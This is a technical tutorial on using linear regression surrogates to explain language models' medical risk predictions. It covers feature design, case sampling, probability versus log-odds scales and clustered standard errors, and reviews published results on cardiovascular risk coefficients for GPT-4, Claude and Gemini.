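# Linear Global Surrogates for Explaining a Language Model's Diagnostic Predictions, and Their Limits

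## What a global surrogate is

A global surrogate is a simple model that approximates the answers of a complicated model over a whole set of cases. Researchers use one when they can see the complicated model's answers but cannot follow how it reaches them. In medicine, the complicated model is now often a large language model. The simple model is usually a linear regression, which epidemiologists have long used to relate risk factors to disease.

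Suppose a doctor describes a patient to a language model: 72 years old, short of breath, heart rate 104, a blood clot in the leg three years ago. The doctor asks how likely it is that the patient has a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, and the model answers 70%. The model calculates that number using billions of parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts, and none of them is labeled "heart rate". Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, call it "practically impossible" to find out what any single parameter encodes. So the doctor cannot look up the reason for the 70%, but can ask again about a patient who differs only in having a normal heart rate, then about another, and record the answers. With enough answers, a regression can summarize them in a single linear formula.

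Heston and Hwang (2026) queried a real model this way in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*. The revised Geneva score is a checklist that doctors use to judge the risk of pulmonary embolism. It has seven yes-or-no findings and three bands of heart rate, which makes 2⁷ × 3 = 384 possible patients. Heston and Hwang gave all 384 to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's language model, asked it to classify each patient's risk as low, intermediate or high, and compared its answers with the checklist. They did not fit a regression, but their complete record of cases and answers is the kind of data a surrogate is fitted to.

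### The terms, on a small example

The *target model* is the language model whose answers we want to explain. A *feature* is a clinical fact about a case written as a number, such as age in years, or 1 if the patient has had a clot before and 0 if not. Here are four patients who differ in two features, with made-up answers from a target model.

| Heart rate 95 or more | Previous clot | Target model's answer | Surrogate's output | Residual |
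|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 5% | +5 |
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 45% | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 25% | −5 |
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 65% | +5 |

*Linear regression* looks for an equation that multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Of all such equations it picks the one with the smallest total of squared misses. For these four patients that is

output = 5 + 40 × (fast heart rate) + 20 × (previous clot).

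The 40 and the 20 are *coefficients*. A coefficient is how much the surrogate's output changes when one feature increases by one unit and the other listed features stay fixed. A fast heart rate therefore adds 40 percentage points whether or not the patient has had a clot. The points in the revised Geneva score work the same way. The doctor adds 5 for a heart rate of 95 or more, 3 for a previous clot, and 1 for age over 65.

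The size of a coefficient depends on the unit of its feature. *On the importance of interpretable machine learning predictions* (Lu, Swisher and colleagues, 2023) gives the coefficients of a model that separates malignant from benign breast masses, including 0.70 for the rating of cell division and 0.06 for thickness. These two can be compared directly because every feature in that model runs from 1 to 10. A coefficient per year of age can't be compared directly with a coefficient per previous clot, because the units differ.

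A *residual* is the target model's answer minus the surrogate's output. For the fourth patient it is 70 − 65 = 5 points. The residuals in the table arise because a fast heart rate raises the target model's answer by 30 points in patients without a previous clot and by 50 points in patients with one. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The surrogate's equation has a single coefficient for heart rate, so it cannot match both effects, and the regression sets the coefficient to 40.

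*R²* condenses the residuals into one figure by comparing them with the misses of a very lazy surrogate, one that gives every patient the average answer:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared residuals) / (sum of squared distances from the average answer).

The average answer in the table is 35%, and the squared distances from it add up to 2,100. The squared residuals add up to 100, so R² is 1 − 100/2,100, or about 0.95. An R² of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces every answer exactly, and an R² of 0 means that it does no better than predicting the average every time. R² can fall below zero on cases that were not used to fit the surrogate.

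The last term, *log-odds*, avoids a problem with percentages, which stop at 0 and 100 while a straight-line equation can go past both. If a third finding were worth another 40 points, the surrogate would predict a probability of 105% for the fourth patient. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1−p)), which has no upper or lower limit. For example, 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.85, and 10% becomes −2.20.

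A better reason to use log-odds comes from Bayes' rule for updating a probability on new evidence. A finding multiplies the odds of disease by a fixed factor, which is how many times more common the finding is among people with the disease than among people without it. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. A finding that triples the odds always adds ln 3, about 1.10, to the log-odds, though it takes one patient from 10% to 25% and another from 70% to 87.5%. Findings add up this way only if they are independent within each group, meaning that among people with the disease, and among people without it, having one finding does not make another more or less likely.

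### Global and local surrogates

A global surrogate uses one equation for a whole set of cases, so its coefficients are averages over that set. These averages depend on the *case distribution*, which is how often each combination of features occurs. The table above has one patient of each kind. If it had a hundred patients of the fourth kind and one of each of the others, the surrogate for the same target model would have a different equation.

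A *local surrogate* approximates the target model only near one chosen case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the familiar method, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, which for a text means deleting words at random, and collects the target model's answer to each copy. It then fits a small linear equation to these answers, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. In the paper's medical illustration, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for that prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

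Local and global surrogates can disagree about the same target model without either being wrong. For the fourth patient in the table, a local surrogate would give a fast heart rate an effect of 50 points, since the model's answer falls from 70% to 20% without it. For the first patient, the local effect would be 30 points, while the global surrogate gives an effect of 40. Ribeiro and colleagues note more generally that a feature can matter overall but not near a particular case, or the reverse.

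The choice between a global and a local surrogate depends on what one wants to know. Elshawi, Al-Mallah and Sakr (2019), in *On the interpretability of machine learning-based model for predicting hypertension*, applied both to a model built on the treadmill tests of 23,095 patients. They note that LIME, a local method, may give totally different explanations for two very similar patients. A global equation avoids this by using the same coefficients for every patient, but it therefore hides cases where the target model weights features differently for different patients.

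### Fidelity and accuracy

*Fidelity* is how closely the surrogate reproduces the target model's outputs. *Accuracy* is how closely predictions match what is true of patients. The two are easy to confuse, which causes a good deal of misunderstanding about surrogates.

In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave a patient's case to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and asked a hundred times for the probability of pneumonia before any test. The median answer was 72%, while the scientific reference range for that patient was 25% to 42%. A surrogate that returned 72% would have excellent fidelity to GPT-4 here but would be badly wrong about the patient. It would still be right as an explanation of GPT-4, because a surrogate is meant to show what GPT-4 does, including its mistakes.

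*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) reported both quantities for a decision tree, a flow chart of simple tests, that served as a surrogate for a neural network classifying heart-disease patients. The tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of the test cases. It was correct on 81.8% of them, and the network on 84.5%.

A surrogate can match its model much more closely than it matches the real outcomes. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate followed the network closely, with an R² of 0.92. Against the real costs, its R² was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for an ordinary linear regression fitted to those costs. Someone who wanted to learn about insurance costs would have done better to fit a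 linear regression to them directly than to use the network and its surrogate. This result doesn't count against using the surrogate to learn about the network.

The accuracy of the target model's own probabilities has to be checked separately, and for each task. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports that the probabilities of a model called Jev were close to the observed frequencies on examination questions but overconfident on diagnostic case descriptions. The second finding is based on only 52 cases.

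### Inputs and outputs are enough

The regression in the small example used only the features of each case and the target model's answer, so it did not require access to the model's internals. Such methods are called *model-agnostic*. They suit commercial language models well because outsiders usually reach those models through an application programming interface (API), which sends text to the company's servers and returns text. Han and colleagues used this approach to test three commercial models on 20,000 simulated patients each, and could run the same procedure on a fourth without changing it.

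There are two other ways to look for an explanation. The easier one is to ask the model for its reasons. Heston and Hwang did something close to this when they asked Claude Opus 4.8 how many points each finding on the Geneva checklist deserved, without naming the checklist. It returned the published points exactly all twenty times. Yet its risk categories matched the checklist's for only 42% of the 384 patients under one wording of the cases and 63% under another.

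Other tests gave similar results. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) blanked out steps of the stated reasoning on medical examination questions, one at a time, and only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) did the same with the clinical concepts that six models cited, and 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. These figures probably understate how faithful stated reasons are, because when several findings point to one diagnosis, removing any one of them can leave the answer unchanged even if the model used them all. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations of themselves do help to predict their behaviour.

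The remaining option is to inspect the model's internals. *PSF-Med* (2026) does this for MedGemma 4B, a medical model, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of components, only about 77 of which are active at a time. The method requires access to the model's parameters, and the components are easy to mislabel. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma and Liang (2026) inserted a few typical words into text that contained no reasoning and found that this activated between 45% and 90% of the components that had seemed to mark reasoning.

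A surrogate avoids both difficulties because it relies on the model's outputs over many cases and needs no access to parameters, but it gives no direct view of the mechanism.

### Where the idea came from

Engineers have long replaced slow computer simulations with quick approximations, and psychologists fitted linear regressions to doctors' judgements well before anyone did the same for a machine. Researchers developed the idea for neural networks in the 1990s. Earlier methods had searched through a network for logical rules that described its behaviour. In 1994, Craven and Shavlik's *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* instead treated rule extraction as a learning problem. A trained network will classify any example it is given, so researchers can train a second, simpler model on its classifications.

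Their program of the following year, TREPAN, built the heart-disease tree described above. It had the network label the original training cases. Wherever the tree needed another branch, TREPAN generated new cases that fitted that part of the tree and had the network label those too. It used at least a thousand cases to choose each branching, however deep in the tree, far more than the 303 patients in the heart-disease data could have supplied. It limited the tree to 15 branchings to keep it readable.

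Later work applied the method to systems that their owners kept secret. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) fitted transparent models to proprietary risk scores, including COMPAS, which American courts have used to predict reoffending. Rodman and colleagues showed in 2023 that a prompt could get the language model GPT-4 to give a numerical probability of disease, which can be used to fit a regression. In 2026, Han and colleagues fitted linear regressions to such probabilities on a large scale.

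Craven and Shavlik's network took in 13 numbers per patient, and their tree used the same 13. A language model takes in text, so a researcher has to code that text into features for the surrogate. The coding may leave out something that the model responds to, or it may contain an *extraction error*, where a feature doesn't match what the text says.

The equation for the four patients starts at 5%, adds 40 points for a fast heart rate, and adds 20 for a previous clot. Although its R² is 0.95, a fast heart rate does not make a 40-point difference for any patient in the table. The equation may show only that the target model's answers vary in roughly this way over cases like these, or it may also show something about how the model arrives at them.

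## Building a linear surrogate step by step

To build a surrogate, a researcher chooses a diagnosis, lists the features, obtains cases, collects the target model's prediction for each case, fits a regression, and reads the resulting equation. For example, the diagnosis could be pulmonary embolism, and the features could be recent surgery and a swollen leg, both of which make a clot more likely. Suppose the target model predicts a 10% probability of embolism for a patient with neither finding, 20% for recent surgery only, 30% for leg swelling only, and 55% for both.

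### Choosing the diagnosis and the features

The question has to name one outcome precisely, because the regression treats all the answers as measurements of the same quantity. Cristofor, Onicescu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding of Preeclampsia Risk Factors in Large Language Models*, asked eight models for the probability of preeclampsia requiring delivery before 37 weeks. Preeclampsia is a disorder of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Without the 37-week limit, some answers might have covered every case of preeclampsia and others only the early, more dangerous kind.

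Features usually come from medical knowledge. For a study of cardiovascular risk, Han and colleagues took 20 established risk factors from the literature. Kashyap, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting explainable dementia types with LLM-aided feature engineering*, had GPT-4 turn passages of the Oxford Textbook of Medicine into short statements such as "The patient exhibits poor memory." Some of the results made no sense ("The patient exhibits thalamus"). The researchers checked all 294 statements by hand and kept 254.

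Each feature then becomes one or more columns of numbers. A yes-or-no finding takes one column of ones and zeros. A feature with three categories, such as never, former and current smoker, takes two columns, because a patient with zeros in both must belong to the remaining category. This recoding turned the 16 risk factors in the preeclampsia study into 22 columns.

No column may be an exact sum of others, because the regression would then have no single best equation. Han and colleagues left out total cholesterol because they had calculated it from three other blood fats already in the regression. Had they included it, raising its coefficient and lowering the other three to match would have left every output unchanged.

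### Where the cases come from

The simplest way to get patients is to simulate them. Han and colleagues gave each numerical feature a distribution wide enough to include both healthy and sick people, made the categories of every other feature equally likely, and drew each feature independently. They generated 20,000 patients this way and described each one in a sentence. Because the features are independent, the regression can easily separate their effects. Findings also occur together often enough to reveal interactions. Simulated patients pose no privacy risk, and the language model can't have memorised them.

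The drawback is that some of the patients are medically implausible. In these data, diabetes status and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar, were drawn separately, so some patients are described as not having diabetes but having an HbA1c in the diabetic range. The surrogate gives the model's predictions for these patients as much weight as its predictions for plausible ones.

When there are few features, a researcher can use every combination instead of sampling at random, as Heston and Hwang did with their 384 patients. This soon becomes impractical as features are added, since 20 yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations.

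Cristofor and colleagues needed only 129 cases because they began with a low-risk reference pregnancy and changed one factor at a time, keeping all others at their reference values. With this design, the number of cases grows only in proportion to the number of features, and each comparison is easy to understand because it involves a single difference.

However, a one-factor-at-a-time design cannot reveal interactions. In the embolism example, it would include the patient with neither finding, the patient with surgery only and the patient with leg swelling only. The model's answers for them are 10%, 20% and 30%. The equation 10 + 10 × (surgery) + 20 × (swelling) fits these three cases with an R² of 1, but it predicts 40% for a patient with both findings, when the model's answer is 55%. Cristofor and colleagues say that their design removes interactions, and they present their coefficients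 as descriptions of the models near one reference pregnancy, so their surrogates are local.

Real clinical notes have the opposite strengths. Findings occur together as they do in practice, and the model reads the kind of text that doctors actually write. But someone has to turn that text into features. Kashyap and colleagues had GPT-4 check 7,450 hospital discharge summaries against each of their 254 statements and answer yes, no or uncertain. This came to 1.9 million checks and took more than 50 days, although a cheaper text-matching step to pick out the likely pairs could cut time and cost by 97%. They compared GPT-4's answers with their own on ten of the features, and its accuracy ranged from 1.0 for loss of libido down to 0.5 for forgetfulness. Errors like these carry over into the coefficients. (The linear model in this study predicts the recorded diagnosis and not another model's answers,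 so it isn't a surrogate, but a surrogate built on notes needs the same extraction step.)

Notes also tend to state the diagnosis. Kashyap and colleagues first deleted "dementia", "alzheimer's" and similar words from their notes. Someone building a surrogate has to do the same, because a model given the words "known pulmonary embolism" will assign that diagnosis a high probability whatever the heart rate is.

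Real records raise two further problems. Han and colleagues point out that the model may have been trained on the records, so its answers could reflect memory of those patients instead of general knowledge. The second problem is privacy. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) says that researchers may not send MIMIC, a widely used collection of hospital records, to third parties through an API. Researchers therefore can't use MIMIC to query a commercial model in the usual way, although a commercial model is often the one they want to explain. PhysioNet strongly recommends running a model locally.

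Structured patient records offer a compromise between simulation and notes. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) inserted the ages, vital signs and laboratory results from the records of 660 hospital patients into a fixed sentence. The combinations of values are real, and there is no extraction error because the researchers wrote the text from the numbers. But the model no longer receives anything a doctor wrote, and the privacy problem remains.

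### Getting a prediction from the model

The most direct method is to ask the model for a percentage. Han and colleagues ended each prompt with the exact reply format, "Risk percentage=" followed by a number with one decimal place, so that a short program could extract the number. They sent each request separately, which kept earlier patients from influencing later answers. The method works with any model that can follow the instruction.

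However, models do not use the whole range of percentages. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence in their answers to general test questions from 0 to 100. Each model used between 15 and 28 different numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 in 68% of cases. The bias toward round numbers persisted even when the scale had unusual limits, such as 0 to 73. These were confidence ratings rather than probabilities of disease, but Han and colleagues found that medical estimates also clustered around certain values.

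Varied cases reduce the harm that rounding does to a surrogate. Suppose a finding should raise the answer by one point, but the model rounds to the nearest five. About one patient in five will be close enough to a rounding boundary for the answer to jump by five points, and for the rest it won't change. The average change is therefore about one point, which is correct. A one-factor-at-a-time design has only a single reference patient, so it can't average out the rounding. A small effect will usually vanish and will occasionally look five times its true size.

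Another method is to ask a yes-or-no question many times and count the yes answers. If the model answers yes with probability p, the share of yes answers in n replies has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For p = 0.3 this is 14 percentage points with ten replies and 5 points with a hundred, so the method needs many queries per patient. It also measures how often the model answers yes, which can differ from the probability the model assigns to the diagnosis. A model that puts the probability of an embolism at 30% might reasonably answer "no" every time, giving a share of zero, because no embolism is more likely.

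The last method uses the probabilities from which the model picks its words. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. If the prompt makes the model answer at once with yes or no, the log-odds are

log-odds = log P(yes) − log P(no).

Computing this difference takes only two numbers from the API, because each log-probability includes a constant that depends on the model's entire vocabulary, and the constant cancels in the subtraction (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026, *Surrogate Fidelity*). One query therefore gives a value that even a very large number of yes-or-no replies would only approximate. But many companies don't provide log-probabilities, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families. The method also doesn't suit a model that reasons at length before it answers, because the probability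 of "yes" then depends on the reasoning the model happened to write.

A model's stated percentage and its token probability can differ greatly for the same patient. Gao and colleagues collected both from two older open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, for sepsis, arrhythmia and heart failure. The token probabilities fell between 0.323 and 0.337 for every patient. A surrogate fitted to them would have almost no variation to explain, so its coefficients would all be close to zero. It would reveal very little about the percentages the same models state when asked. A report on a surrogate should therefore specify whether it was fitted to stated percentages or token probabilities.

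### Variation between runs

The same prompt can produce different answers each time it is run. *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain* (2024) reports five runs of GPT-4 over the same 10,000 simulated patients. The correlations between pairs of runs ranged from 0.87 to 0.98. At 0.87, one run accounts for only about three quarters of the variation in another.

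Much of this variation depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most likely token, at least in principle. Han and colleagues tried several temperatures with GPT-4 and chose zero, where the surrogate predicted real patients' outcomes best, though the differences were minimal. At higher temperatures, the average prediction rose and fewer replies followed the required format.

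Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. At temperature zero, a model that would say yes 60% of the time at its ordinary setting always says yes, and one that would say yes 40% of the time never does. The replies become more consistent, but the difference between the two cases grows from 20 points to 100. The temperature is therefore part of the definition of the surrogate's target model. If doctors use the model at its default temperature, a surrogate built at zero describes a slightly different system. Cristofor and colleagues used the public websites with default settings, which is closer to ordinary use, but they could not determine all the settings. They also queried each case only once, so they could not measure the variation between runs.

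### Fitting the equation

The surrogate has the form

output = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ,

where each x is a feature, each b after the first is a coefficient, and b₀, the *intercept*, is the output when every feature is zero. *Least squares* chooses the values of b that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − b₀ − b₁xᵢ₁ − … − bₖxᵢₖ)²,

the sum over all cases of the squared difference between the model's answer yᵢ and the surrogate's output. If X is the table of features, with one row per case and an extra column of ones for the intercept, and y is the list of answers, then the solution is

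b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The inverse in this formula exists only if no column is an exact linear combination of the others, which is why total cholesterol had to be removed.

For the embolism example the formula amounts to three equations. The surrogate's outputs must have the same total as the model's answers over all four patients, over the two patients with surgery, and over the two with leg swelling:

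4b₀ + 2b₁ + 2b₂ = 1.15

2b₀ + 2b₁ + b₂ = 0.75

2b₀ + b₁ + 2b₂ = 0.85

The solution is b₀ = 0.0625, b₁ = 0.175 for surgery and b₂ = 0.275 for leg swelling. When every combination occurs equally often, a quicker way to find b₁ and b₂ is to average each feature's effects. Surgery raises the model's answer by 10 points in patients without leg swelling and by 25 points in patients with it, for an average of 17.5. Leg swelling raises it by 20 points without surgery and by 35 with it, for an average of 27.5.

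The averages shift when the case distribution changes. If only one patient in ten has a swollen leg, whether or not they have had surgery, the coefficient for surgery becomes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 25 = 11.5 points. Han and colleagues gave every category an equal share, assuming that the shares should not influence the coefficients in a large enough dataset. That is true if the target model's answers are additive, but not if they contain interactions.

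### Probability or log-odds

The same four answers can also go into the regression as log-odds. The table shows both fits, with the log-odds outputs turned back into probabilities in the last column.

| Recent surgery | Leg swelling | Model's answer | Output, fitted on probability | Model's log-odds | Output, fitted on log-odds | The same, as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.0625 | −2.20 | −2.26 | 0.095 |
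| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.2375 | −1.39 | −1.33 | 0.210 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.3375 | −0.85 | −0.79 | 0.313 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.5125 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.535 |

On the log-odds scale, surgery adds 0.81 without leg swelling and 1.05 with it, so its coefficient is the average, about 0.93. Leg swelling adds 1.35 without surgery and 1.59 with it, so its coefficient is about 1.47, again the average. The intercept is −2.26.

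Each coefficient, once exponentiated, multiplies the odds. A coefficient of 0.93 multiplies them by e^0.93, or about 2.5, and a coefficient of 1.47 multiplies them by about 4.3. Surgery, with a coefficient of 0.93, therefore raises a patient's predicted probability from 10% to 22%, or from 50% to 72%. A surrogate fitted on the probability scale is simpler to read, because surgery always adds 17.5 percentage points.

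The surrogate fits log-odds much more closely than probabilities. On the probability scale, every residual is 3.75 percentage points in size. The squared residuals sum to 0.0056 and the squared distances from the average sum to 0.1119, so R² is 0.95. On log-odds, the corresponding sums are 0.014 and 3.034, and R² is 0.995. These two R² values aren't directly comparable because they measure shares of different totals. A fairer comparison uses the last column of the table, where the largest error is 1.5 percentage points and R², calculated on probabilities, is again above 0.99.

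The same target model appears to have a clear interaction on the probability scale but to be almost perfectly additive in log-odds. Surgery changes the predicted probability by 25 percentage points when the leg is swollen and by 10 when it isn't, so its effect is 2.5 times as large with a swollen leg. In log-odds, it is only 1.3 times as large.

The choice of scale can reverse the direction of an interaction. If the two findings did not interact, the model's answer for the patient with both would be 40% on the probability scale and 49% on the log-odds scale. Had the model answered 45%, the combined effect of the findings would be larger than the sum of their separate effects in percentage points but smaller in log-odds. Any claim that a model "combines" two findings therefore has to specify the scale.

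A model that combines independent findings by Bayes' rule should look roughly linear in log-odds. Fitting the surrogate in log-odds also rules out impossible probabilities. Han and colleagues instead fitted cardiovascular risk on the percentage scale, and their equation for GPT-4 gives a healthy 40-year-old woman a risk below −10%.

A model's predictions can be closer to linear in probability than in log-odds. If a model gave the four patients probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, a linear surrogate would fit exactly on the probability scale but have an R² of about 0.98 on log-odds. A model might well behave like this if it had learned to add points as a clinical checklist does. It makes sense to fit a surrogate on each scale and look at the residuals.

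Log-odds are also infinite at 0% and 100%, so a researcher has to replace those answers with something like 1% and 99%. The choice of replacement can change the result a lot. An answer of 0% becomes −4.6 if it is replaced with 1%, but −6.9 if it is replaced with 0.1%. Rounding also distorts log-odds more near 0% and 100%. The step from 1% to 2% is 0.70 in log-odds, while the step from 50% to 51% is only 0.04. If a model gives many answers close to zero, the way it rounds can influence the coefficients more than its medical knowledge does. With repeated yes-or-no replies, logistic regression avoids the infinities because it works directly with the counts, even when every reply about a patient is "no".

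### Standardisation and regularisation

*Standardisation* makes coefficients with different units comparable by subtracting each feature's average from its values and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the feature varies. If the answer rises by 0.5 points per year of age and the standard deviation of age is 15 years, the standardised coefficient is 7.5 points per standard deviation. In ordinary least squares, standardisation doesn't change the surrogate's outputs or its R².

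Standardised coefficients can mislead when findings are rare. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no feature is 0.5 if half the patients have it, but only 0.22 if 5% do. A finding that adds 20 points to the model's answer whenever it is present would have a standardised coefficient of 10 in the first case and about 4 in the second. For yes-or-no findings, the plain coefficient is usually easier to interpret.

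*Regularisation* adds a penalty for large coefficients to the sum of squares. *Ridge regression* adds λΣb², which shrinks all the coefficients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The *lasso* adds λΣ|b|, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Both penalties usually leave out the intercept, and both require standardised features, or at least features with similar units, because otherwise measuring height in centimetres instead of metres would change the penalty. Cristofor and colleagues used a version of the lasso that keeps a fixed number of features.

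A penalty helps when there are many features and few cases, as there would be with 254 statements and a few hundred notes. Without it, the regression would fit chance patterns in those notes. But a penalty also makes the coefficients describe the target model less accurately. On the probability scale of the embolism example, with the features centred on their averages, a ridge penalty of λ = 1 halves both coefficients, from 0.175 to 0.0875 for surgery and from 0.275 to 0.1375 for leg swelling. A lasso penalty of λ = 0.4 leaves 0.075 for leg swelling and zero for surgery. Someone who took the lasso equation to describe the model would conclude that it ignores surgery, when surgery raises its answer by 10 to 25 percentage points. With 20 features and 20,000 simulated patients, there is little reason to use a penalty.

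### Why ten replies are not ten cases

Han and colleagues collected ten replies for each of their 20,000 cardiovascular patients and fitted the regression to all 200,000 rows. Repeating the question reduces the noise in each patient's answer but adds no new patients. The ten rows for each patient are therefore not independent, although the usual formula for standard errors assumes they are.

The rows are not independent because the surrogate tends to miss in the same direction for all ten replies to a patient. If it underestimates one reply by five points, perhaps because it lacks an interaction term, it will underestimate the other nine by about as much. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the need for a correction depends on the study's design, particularly on whether groups of rows received their values together. Here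 all ten replies to a patient have identical features, so the standard errors clearly need the correction.

*Clustered standard errors* solve the problem by treating each patient as one unit. The usual formula squares each residual separately and adds up the squares. The clustered formula first adds up the residuals within a patient, each multiplied by the patient's features, and only then squares the sum. Ten residuals of +5 contribute 10 × 5² = 250 in the usual calculation, but (10 × 5)² = 2,500 in the clustered one. If the residuals were independent, positive and negative ones would mostly cancel within each patient, and the two calculations would agree on average. In matrix form the estimated variance of the coefficients is

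V = (XᵀX)⁻¹ (Σ X_gᵀ e_g e_gᵀ X_g) (XᵀX)⁻¹,

where X_g and e_g are the features and residuals of all the replies for patient g, and the sum runs over patients.

Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a simple formula for how far the usual calculation goes wrong. If every group has N rows with identical features, the true variance is larger by a factor of

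1 + ρ(N − 1),

where ρ is the correlation between residuals in the same group. With ten replies and ρ = 0.5 the factor is 5.5, so the standard errors should be 2.3 times as large. If the ten replies are practically identical, ρ is close to 1, the factor is close to 10, and the standard errors should be about 3.2 times as large.

This matters for the smaller coefficients. Han and colleagues do not mention clustering, and their confidence intervals are about as narrow as 200,000 independent rows would give. For Gemini 1.5 Pro they report a coefficient of −0.046 for uric acid, with an interval from −0.071 to −0.021, and take this as a sign that the model has the relationship backwards. Even with ρ = 0.5, the interval would widen to between about −0.105 and 0.013, which includes zero. The large coefficients would still be clearly different from zero. GPT-4's coefficient for diabetes, for example,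 is 14.6 points, and its interval would still be less than half a point wide.

An equally good remedy is to average each patient's ten replies first and fit the regression to 20,000 rows, one per patient. The coefficients are identical if every patient has the same number of replies. With log-odds, the result depends on whether the researcher averages the replies before or after converting them. Replies of 10% and 50% average 30%, but the average of their log-odds corresponds to 25%, so a researcher should decide in advance which average to use.

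Sometimes the natural group is larger than one case. If a researcher makes several versions of the same clinical note, the versions share all the unedited text, so the researcher should cluster by original note. Cameron and Miller add that the method becomes unreliable with fewer than roughly 20 to 50 groups, so a thousand edited versions of 15 notes would not be enough.

More replies also bring diminishing returns. Miller calculates this for the average score on a test where answers are marked right or wrong and the questions' difficulty is evenly spread. Asking every question twice instead of once reduces the variance of that average by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

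The same reasoning applies to a surrogate's coefficients. Their variance is roughly proportional to (m + s/K)/n, where n is the number of patients, K is the number of replies per patient, s is the variance of replies to the same patient, and m is the surrogate's mean squared error without noise in the replies. For a fixed total of n × K queries, the variance is smallest when K is 1. Some repeats are still worth having because s can't be estimated without them, but a few hundred patients are enough for that. Han and colleagues could have used the rest of their 200,000 queries on new patients, one query each, and the usual standard errors would have needed no correction for repeated replies.

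## What surrogates of medical language models have found

Much of what is known about global linear surrogates of medical language models comes from Han and colleagues, who built them for four predictions: the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, the ten-year risk of stroke, the rate at which the kidneys filter blood, and lung function. The first two are forecasts of a future event and the last two are estimates of a measurement, so none is a diagnosis in the narrow sense, though doctors use such numbers when they diagnose and treat. The target models were a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on a model from 2026.

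### Cardiovascular risk

The table shows some coefficients from the cardiovascular experiment, which used 20 risk factors and 20,000 simulated patients. The coefficients are in percentage points of ten-year risk.

| Risk factor | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more year of age | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Diabetes | 14.6 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 12.4 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
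| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) | 7.0 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Current smoker rather than non-smoker | 5.4 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Systolic blood pressure 10 mmHg higher | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.23 |
| Waist-hip ratio 0.1 higher | 0.04 | 0.39 | −0.03 |
| Uric acid 1 mg/dL higher | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The direction of a factor's effect on the risk is nearly always the same across the three models, but the size of the effect can differ a lot. A patient with both diabetes and chronic kidney disease gets an extra 27 points from the GPT-4 surrogate, 13 from Claude's and 10 from Gemini's. Guidelines recommend a statin at a risk of 7.5% or higher, so differences this large could change a patient's treatment.

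Han and colleagues highlight two much smaller coefficients. A high waist-hip ratio, which is waist measurement divided by hip measurement, is an established risk factor for heart disease. Its coefficient is 0.426 for GPT-4 (95% confidence interval 0.137 to 0.714), 3.948 for Claude (3.734 to 4.162) and −0.313 for Gemini (−0.660 to 0.034). Claude's coefficient is 9.3 times GPT-4's, and Gemini's has the wrong sign, though it isn't significantly different from zero.

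These differences look smaller among actual patients, because the coefficients give the change in risk for a whole unit of the ratio and people differ by far less than that. In the UK Biobank, a large British health study, the middle half of the participants whom Han and colleagues analyzed had ratios between 0.80 and 0.93. Moving from 0.80 to 0.93 adds 0.5 points to the risk in Claude's surrogate and 0.06 points in GPT-4's. If the standard errors are corrected for the ten replies per patient, again assuming a correlation of 0.5 between residuals, GPT-4's interval also includes zero, leaving only Claude's coefficient clearly positive.

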